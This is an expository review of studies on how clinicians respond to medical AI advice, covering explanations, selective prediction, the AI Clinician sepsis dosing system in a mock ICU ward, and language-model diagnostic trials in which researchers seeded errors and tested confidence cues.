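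Clinicians may like explanations that don't help them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations increased 116 clinicians' trust in the software and confidence in their diagnoses but did not improve their accuracy. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reported that accuracy improved, so the evidence from dermatology is mixed. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs. A simple explanation influenced them no more than the AI's suggestion alone, and how useful they considered the explanation did not predict whether it changed their prescriptions. A hospital that surveys its doctors about explanations may therefore learn which ones they prefer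 without finding out which ones help them catch errors.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of clinicians estimating gestational age from scans, found no significant difference in the time they spent on each image, which averaged 17.2 seconds without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them. Clinicians would probably have taken longer if the explanations had made them check more carefully.

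Written explanations seem to have more influence than heat maps, for better and worse. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 exam-style cases each, with five drugs to choose from in each case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then did so again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Half of the students also received the model's written explanations. One explanation, for a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, supported one drug over another by comparing his cholesterol and triglyceride levels with recommended targets. The researchers paid the students for accurate estimates, which gave them a reason to report what they really believed.

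The model was right in about 73% of cases. When it was right, students who saw its explanations gave the correct drug an average probability of 93.7%, compared with 87.4% for those who saw only the recommendation. When it was wrong, the explanations lowered the average probability given to the correct drug from 14.3% to 9.4%. The students' first answers show which of them the explanations helped and which they misled.

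| Student's first choice | Model's advice | Points on the correct drug, no reasons given | Points on the correct drug, reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

In the third row, students who had the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation moved most of their points away from the correct drug, even when the recommendation came without reasons. They moved still more when it came with reasons. The second row shows the benefit of giving reasons, as students who had started with the wrong drug were more willing to switch to the right one.

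Khanna and colleagues explain both effects with a simple model of persuasion. Suppose a student has no idea which of five drugs is correct and gives each 20%. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, the student should put 73% on whichever drug it recommends. A student who puts 88% there is treating the AI as if it were 88% accurate. In the researchers' account, a fluent explanation adds this kind of extra weight, and adds just as much to a wrong recommendation, because a language model can argue equally plausibly for either. The students' answers fit this account. When the AI gave reasons, they updated as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without reasons, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%.

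The explanations still helped on balance, because the model was right far more often than it was wrong:

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the two effects stayed the same size, the explanations would do net harm only with a model that was right less than about 44% of the time. However, if a hospital added explanations to help its doctors catch errors, the doctors would catch fewer of them.

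Half of the students saw percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, a simple version of the accuracy cues that researchers have tried with language-model advice. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages worsen the harm from explanations, because explanations lowered performance on wrong advice by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. Given the standard errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. Students who saw percentages also put more on the correct drug when the advice was wrong. With explanations, they put 11.6% on it, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation. Percentages seem to have made students more cautious about both good and bad advice.

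The participants were students answering exam questions, and experienced doctors might more easily resist a plausible but wrong argument. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in each of 12 photographs. Some saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, and others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. Correct predictions greatly improved accuracy, and wrong ones barely changed it, whatever explanation came with them. Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, discussed the version published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, where he argues that experts can check an explanation against what they already know.

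Wrong advice could not lower accuracy much on this task, because physicians without help named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the photographs that the model got wrong, copying every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy there by 11 or 12 points at most. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would not have changed the result. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians started at 73% and lost 11 points. The lay people whom Xu and colleagues tested on a simpler task, telling melanomas from harmless moles, started at about 70%. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points on their own and by 21.1 points with a language model's explanation. Physicians may well be more resistant to wrong advice than lay people, but a task that physicians nearly always fail without help is a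 poor test of that.

Physicians' accuracy rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and by 18 with a language model's explanation, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant. This is weak support for Zewe's statement, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation.

Xu and colleagues also found that physicians deferred more when they saw the model's answer before forming their own. Physicians counted as deferential if they got every case wrong that the model got wrong, and each saw only two or three such cases. At an accuracy of 11.5%, roughly three in four physicians would get them all wrong even if they ignored the model. The largest increase in the deferential share was 19 points, among physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. With 153 physicians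 spread over eight conditions, that is about four people. Asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the aid's answer may still be a good idea, but this experiment is only slight evidence that it protects physicians.

### Leaving the wrong predictions out

If clinicians can't tell from an explanation that a prediction is wrong, a developer could try selective prediction, in which the aid withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and notifies the clinician when it does. The clinician then decides alone, and in theory should do as well as without an aid.

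Researchers have usually tested this idea by simulation. They collect physicians' unaided answers and a model's answers on the same cases, then simulate a team by using the model's answer when the model is confident and the physician's recorded answer when it is not. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh et al., 2023) compared strategies of this kind for reading chest X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury. A strategy in which the model read first and deferred to physicians when uncertain did better than the physicians or the model alone.

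But the physicians in the simulation answered without an aid, and the calculation assumes that they would have given the same answers after reading that an AI model had analyzed the patient's case but its prediction was withheld. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians from nine US states, again on acute respiratory failure.

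The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients' records. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to establish whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause of the respiratory failure. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each condition, making 135 predictions in total. A score of 50 or more meant the condition was likely.

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with the reviewers' diagnoses. They selected 28 predictions, which concerned 23 of the patients. About 90% of these were wrong, and the researchers included a few correct ones because a real selection method would make mistakes. The other 107 predictions stayed visible to everyone who had the aid. Jabbour and colleagues describe the method as withholding every wrong prediction, but they also report an average accuracy of 91% for the visible ones, so about ten wrong predictions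 seem to have remained.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without an aid. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's scores, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score the researchers withheld. Three of these six cases had at least one withheld score. When the researchers introduced the model after the third case, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

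Clinicians then diagnosed the patient and chose treatments: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A false negative is a condition the patient had but the clinician did not diagnose or treat. A false positive is a diagnosis of, or treatment for, a condition the patient did not have. The table covers only the 28 selected predictions.

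| | No aid | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment: false positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis: false negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis: false positive rate | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions reduced treatment accuracy by 12 points, about as much as in the earlier experiment. Withholding those predictions recovered 5 of the points, and accuracy was then no longer significantly lower than without an aid. Unnecessary treatment returned to its normal rate, but clinicians still missed needed treatment as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Of every 100 conditions that needed treatment, they left about 42 untreated after reading that the model deferred to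 them, compared with 31 when they had no aid. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure.

The evidence for that increase comes from the treatment decisions. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen as their main outcome before collecting any data, recovered almost completely, to 62%. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. A simulation would have used 63% for diagnostic accuracy on the withheld predictions, close to the actual figure. For treatment, it would have used an accuracy of 62% when clinicians achieved only 55%, and a rate of missed treatments of 31% when the actual rate was 42%.

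When the model deferred, clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose a condition, but no worse at telling who had it. Their sensitivity dropped by 7 points and their specificity rose by 7, so the sum of the two was unchanged. The effect on treatment looks worse, because clinicians missed more treatments without giving fewer unnecessary ones.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the message had this effect, despite having no medical content, because some clinicians took it to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the withheld condition. For example, a breathless patient might have a score of 85 for heart failure, 10 for COPD and a deferral for pneumonia. Heart failure would account for the symptoms, so a clinician might prescribe diuretics and think no more about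 antibiotics. With no scores at all, the same clinician would have had to consider all three conditions. The message also indicates that the case was difficult for the model, and clinicians did rate these cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred, with an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without an aid.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that the visible scores matter. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues (2022) in which people saw either all of the model's output or none of it. In that study, deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. A hospital could test this by hiding all three scores whenever one is doubtful, although clinicians would then lose some correct predictions.

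Experience with decision support tools may help too. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the model deferred than when they had no aid. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included a higher share of physicians. The survey also asked about decision support tools in general, so a doctor who had only seen drug warnings could have answered yes.

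Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could account for some of the change in every comparison with unaided work. These effects could not explain a difference between the group that saw the wrong predictions and the group that did not, because the researchers assigned clinicians to those groups at random and both had the aid for the same part of the survey.

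Selective prediction still gave the highest treatment accuracy across all 135 predictions. On the 107 that stayed visible, accuracy was 76% without the aid, 81% with every score shown and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting these and the results for the 28 withheld predictions by number gives overall accuracies of about 73% without the aid, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective prediction. A hospital might accept that result if it could also reduce the missed treatments.

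A working aid could not obtain this result in the same way, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They did this deliberately, to study clinicians' reactions separately from the quality of the selection method. A working aid does not have the true diagnosis and has to rely on something like its own confidence, so it will withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

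A model's confidence can be a useful guide to when its predictions should be withheld. Farzaneh and colleagues found that physicians were more accurate than the model on the X-rays about which it was least confident. But confidence offers little protection against a shortcut, because a model that relies on one can be confidently wrong. The model that associated old age with pneumonia gave patients over 80 a high score, so a rule that withheld only borderline scores would still have shown those predictions.

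## A simulated intensive care bedside: when doctors notice unsafe advice

The Michigan researchers could check each prediction against an agreed diagnosis, but nobody can check a drug dose that way. Each patient received only one treatment, and the record doesn't show what another would have done. Researchers at Imperial College London built a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. They later tested 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward, and the doctors stopped dangerous recommendations most of the time.

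### Learning doses from past patients

Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill. In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping and then add a vasopressor. Specialists still disagree about how to balance fluid and vasopressors.

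The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis. Most AI research on sepsis has instead tried to detect it early, and some hospitals use early-warning alerts. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the AI Clinician with reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that leads to the best final outcome. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital into four-hour steps. For each step, they assigned the patient to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as pulse and blood results, and the treatment to one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses (five levels of each). They scored survival for 90 days as +100 and death as −100.

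From these data, the program estimated the value of each treatment in each state, meaning the average outcome expected if the best available treatment followed at every later step. Its policy, or rule for choosing treatments, was to pick the one with the highest value in each state. On 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, the researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

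The lower mortality is weaker evidence than it sounds. Doctors gave patients in the second set no vasopressor 83% of the time, and the system would have given none 70% of the time, so doctors and system must have agreed on none at least 53% of the time. Vasopressor doses matched 58% of the time, so nearly all the matches were cases where both doses were zero, and patients who don't need a vasopressor are usually less ill.

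### Why records cannot settle whether the advice is good

The estimated values have a similar weakness, because they come from patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the difficulty; their group included several of the AI Clinician's developers. The standard method gives each past patient a weight and then averages the weighted outcomes:

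$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\text{probability that the policy chooses the treatment given at step } t}{\text{probability that doctors choose it}}$$

If the policy always picks a single treatment for each state, the top of the fraction is 1 when the patient received that treatment and 0 otherwise. Suppose a patient received the recommended treatment at two steps, and doctors choose that treatment 50% of the time in the first state and 20% in the second. The weight is 1/0.5 × 1/0.2 = 10, so this patient counts as ten. If the patient received a different treatment at any step, the weight is zero. The sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used averaged 13 steps. Even if doctors gave the recommended combination half the time at each step, only about one patient in 8,000 would match at every step, or about two of the 17,083.

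Other versions of the method reduce this noise but introduce bias. Gottesman and colleagues compared several of them on sepsis data. With one version, a learned policy appeared to do better than the doctors, but its possible advantage disappeared with another. The records also omit things that doctors can see. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that a doctor who knows more about the patient than the record contains may get better results than a policy with a higher estimated value.

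These weaknesses can produce dangerous advice. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the calculation favoured minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried. The researchers also repeated the step that sorts patients into states, using a different random start, and the resulting policies agreed on treatment only 26% of the time.

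The AI Clinician's developers tried to prevent the first problem by excluding treatments that doctors almost never gave. Critics had found that a policy of never giving either drug often scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers replied that this comparison counts only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They said the same bias can't explain their own policy's score, because their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. They also reported that doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where doctors had given it 5% of the time or less. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

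### Six patients in a mock ward

Until a trial shows whether such advice helps, its safety depends heavily on the doctor at the bedside. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors notice unsafe advice. The 38 participants ranged from doctors in training to consultants, and about half had less than five years of intensive care experience. The researchers told them that the AI system had done well on past records but had not been evaluated on new patients.

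Each doctor saw six patients. The room had a mannequin to examine, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse and gave standard answers. After assessing each patient, the doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A large screen then showed the AI recommendation with four explanations. The doctor prescribed again, then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

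The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using an AI system. Each doctor received four safe and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to establish some trust. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose of fluid, vasopressor or both, a definition based on earlier work on the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). One unsafe recommendation sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. The drug narrows the blood vessels, which makes it harder for the heart to push blood forward, so more of it leaks back. Other intensive care doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). Nobody knows the ideal dose,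 so the labels reflect what most specialists would consider dangerous.

| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose after seeing it | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose after seeing it | 0.01 mcg/kg/min | 0.08 mcg/kg/min |

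Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or 83%. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92%, but this includes about seven cases in which the doctor would have let the advice through and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues think a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the advice. No senior doctor reviewed these cases, so 83% is the safer figure for what the participants caught themselves.

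The doctors also stopped about 44 safe recommendations. In the experiment, a third of all the advice was unsafe, so more than half of what they stopped was unsafe. If an aid gave unsafe advice once in 50 recommendations, doctors who behaved the same way would stop about 17 unsafe and 284 safe recommendations in every thousand. Stopping safe advice need not harm the patient, because the doctor then prescribes their own dose. But a system meant to improve on current practice must sometimes recommend what doctors would not have done. If doctors reject any dose far from their usual one, they will also reject some of the system's best advice.

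A doctor who would stop a recommendation may still move their own prescription towards it. Festor and colleagues calculated the same weight-of-advice measure that Rosbach and colleagues used for pathologists, and it did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because the unsafe doses were so extreme, moving a similar fraction of the way towards them could mean a much larger change in dose. The average vasopressor change of 0.08 after unsafe advice was twice the typical gap between one doctor's first prescription and the group average, which Nagendran and colleagues put at 0.04 for half of the participants. The doctors whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for help, which is reassuring if help is available.

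### What the eye tracker recorded

The doctors wore glasses that recorded where they were looking. The glasses produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 doctors. Of those 19, 6 (32%) were senior, compared with 55% of all participants, so the gaze results come mostly from junior doctors. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eye rests on one place. Fixations on the AI screen averaged 962 in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones, and nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors evidently noticed something unusual about the unsafe doses.

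Fixations show where someone looked but not what they concluded. People may look at a number for longer because they suspect it is wrong, or because a strange number takes longer to read. But blink rate, which usually falls as people concentrate, suggests that doctors concentrated less on the AI output than on the patient, chart and monitor. They blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI output and 12 times a minute while looking at the other three.

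Doctors did not look back at the patient, chart or monitor more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a lack of effort to find out what was wrong with the advice. But the doctors may have had little need to look again. They had just examined the patient and written down a dose, so they could compare it with a very different recommendation without rechecking the chart.

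The experiment provided less evidence about explanations. Two of the four gave the predicted effect on mortality and the margin by which the recommended treatment beat the alternatives, and the others listed the most influential measurements and past cases. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. Doctors also saw the same explanations for a patient whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so the experiment could not test whether an accurate explanation would reveal a bad dose. The doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

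### Senior help and a persuasive nurse

Before seeing any recommendation, doctors in the experiment wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases. That rose to 57% after unsafe advice and did not change significantly after safe advice. Junior doctors asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, but the two groups were about equal, at 94% and 91%, once requests for help were counted. An aid that is acceptable on a day shift may therefore be riskier at night, when a junior doctor has no one to ask.

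In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, after the doctor had decided whether to stop the advice, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change their mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe recommendation but then let it through. None of the doctors who had accepted unsafe advice went on to stop it, although there can only have been a handful of them.

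Two in 38 is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 18%, so the experiment shows that a colleague can talk a doctor into accepting unsafe advice but not how often this happens. A consultant who favoured the system might persuade junior doctors more often than a nurse did. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the system's benefits, limits and legal position would have protected the two doctors, but they did not test this. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed as many automation failures as people working alone, so adding a second person does not guarantee that failures are noticed.

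### Why doctors caught so many errors

The very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues caught 45.5% of wrong suggestions, little more than half the rate in the intensive care simulation. The frequency of errors probably doesn't explain the difference, because about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong in both studies. But the two rates are hard to compare, because radiologists had to give the correct category, whereas intensive care doctors only had to reject the unsafe dose, even if the dose they then prescribed was also poor.

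The errors were also much easier to notice. A wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step from the right one, whereas here the researchers deliberately chose extreme doses. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of unsafe advice that doctors stopped. The procedure also helped doctors catch the errors, because they had committed to a dose before seeing the advice and were then asked directly whether to stop it, a question that invites them to look for danger.

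Being observed may have made the doctors more careful. They wore eye-tracking glasses and carried a laptop in a backpack, while one researcher played the nurse and another noted their answers. The lack of time pressure may also have helped. They had no time limit and no other patients waiting, and they took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. Earlier experiments give only weak support to either explanation. Accountability that experimenters imposed on pilots made no significant difference, and a countdown did not make pathologists switch to wrong answers more often.

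General suspicion can't be the whole explanation. The same doctors, under the same observation and with the same time, stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations but only 29% of safe ones, so they were responding to the doses. The explanations on the screen could not have produced that difference alone, because they were identical in both versions of a case. The experiment didn't test whether doctors would have recognized the dangerous doses as well if they had been busy, unobserved or not asked about stopping them. A follow-up could keep the same room and patients and make the wrong doses gradually less extreme.

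*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, gives some idea of how doctors handle less extreme disagreements. The study rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients. The researchers chose moments when the system's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done. For one patient with low blood pressure, the system recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid, while most senior doctors deciding without it wanted more fluid and no change in vasopressor. Some clinicians ignored the system and others relied on it, but many negotiated, following one part of a recommendation and rejecting or delaying another. Asking doctors only whether they would stop the whole recommendation would miss this. If the system recommended moderate overdoses of both fluid and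 vasopressor, a doctor could refuse the extra fluid, accept part of the extra vasopressor and still give too much vasopressor.

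## Diagnosis with a language model: wrong advice and false agreement

An intensive care doctor can recognize an extreme dose at a glance, but a wrong diagnosis from a language model is usually harder to recognize because the model supports it with findings from the patient's case. If the doctor enters a suspected diagnosis along with the symptoms and test results, the model may simply repeat that diagnosis in what looks like an independent opinion.

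### A high-scoring model that barely helped

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 American physicians in late 2023. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the answers. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

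Goh and colleagues suggest that prompts may explain the gap, because a model's answer depends on the wording of the question and they had refined their own prompt beforehand. The physicians may also have received good answers but kept their own. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, notes that the trial did not show that overconfidence was the cause. GPT-4's 92% comes from only three runs through the same six cases, so the confidence interval for its lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points.

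Later trials had better results. In a second trial by Goh's group, described in the same review, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 70 physicians on the six cases from the first Goh trial, using the same scoring. They customized GPT-4 to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they consulted the model after writing their own answers and 85% if they began with the model. The model alone scored close to 90%.

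The 75% is the average for the first answers of the physicians who then consulted the model, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case a second time. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a pooled analysis in which clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. However, there was a substantial risk that the studies were biased and that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

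The models in these trials gave mostly good advice, so physicians generally benefited from following it. The average scores are weak evidence of how physicians respond to bad advice.

### Seeded errors in half of the cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues deliberately included bad advice in a trial they ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. NEJM AI published the trial in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

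Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult a diagnostic recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for each if they wished. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 physicians, while for the other 22 the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning on much the same elements as in the Goh trial.

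| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points where the advice was wrong, and the share of correct leading diagnoses by about 37. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The advice could not have misled physicians who never looked at it, so the loss among those who did look may have been nearer 40 points on the reasoning score. This estimate is rough because physicians who noticed one error may have become suspicious of the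 correct recommendations too.

All the physicians in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. But they could still be misled by the software after taking it, even when they were free to ignore the software's advice. That is a reason to be cautious about relying on training alone, which was only a partial remedy in the aviation experiments.

Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial did not measure performance without AI help. The 14-point difference between the groups therefore combines the harm from three bad recommendations with the loss of the three good ones that the other group received.

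### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A doctor who hears a plausible but mistaken opinion from a human colleague will also do worse.

The objection is reasonable because following advice counts as automation bias only if the trust is excessive. One group in this trial received wrong advice half the time, but physicians had no reason to expect so many errors from a model that does well on written cases. Someone who sensibly follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will still be misled when it is wrong. The physicians' lower accuracy when the advice was wrong therefore doesn't establish that they trusted the model too much.

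Researchers could test for automation bias by giving physicians the same flawed text and telling some that ChatGPT wrote it and others that a colleague did. A third group would get no advice. If both labels lowered scores equally compared with the third group, the physicians would have been responding to the content and not its source. If the text lowered scores more under ChatGPT's name, that would be evidence of automation bias. In experiments on other tasks, researchers have varied only the label on the advice.

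But that comparison would leave out one way in which a language model could be worse than a colleague, because both groups would read the same fluent text. A real colleague might hesitate, or give a poor reason that exposes the mistake. To test this, researchers would need to collect real advice from doctors and models on cases where both were wrong, and show it to physicians without naming the source. Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. An experiment by Khanna and colleagues gives this idea some support. Written explanations made students put more weight on wrong recommendations, but the experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

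The right remedy for a hospital depends on why doctors follow wrong advice, even though the harm to a misdiagnosed patient is the same either way. Warnings about software might help if doctors trust advice too much because it comes from software. If any well-argued mistake would mislead them, the hospital has to reduce the number of mistakes or give doctors something to check the advice against.

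### The same doctors before and after the advice

A dermatology study has the baseline that the Pakistani trial lacked. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and then has a language model answer a question with citations. In the experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors.

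Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. We can also calculate from the published counts how accurate they were when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right alone | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing CORA's answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

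The catch rate was 34%. The same physicians had got 52% of these answers right on their own, so the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points. Overall, the correct advice helped more than the wrong advice hurt, because CORA was right seven times out of eight.

The physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that it contradicted. They switched more often when CORA was right and they were wrong, adopting its answer in 64% of those cases. Chanda and colleagues describe the physicians' reliance as discriminating but poorly calibrated.

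Citations seem to have affected whether physicians kept their own answer when CORA was wrong. The physicians rated whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. In cases where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did.

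Relying on citations was reasonable up to a point. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated its sources thought they supported the answer, and 65.8% when most did not. Convincing citations for wrong answers are therefore rare, but they remove a doctor's main reason to reject the answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians who were already unsure may have been readier to see support in a source, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

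### A traffic light on the advice

Physicians can't always tell good advice from bad, so Qazi and his colleagues tried giving them cues about its reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again worked through six cases with optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. For all of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, next to each recommendation, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

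The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A low score from one model can therefore be enough to warn the doctor. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, scores of 100%, 100% and 40% would average 80% and produce a red light.

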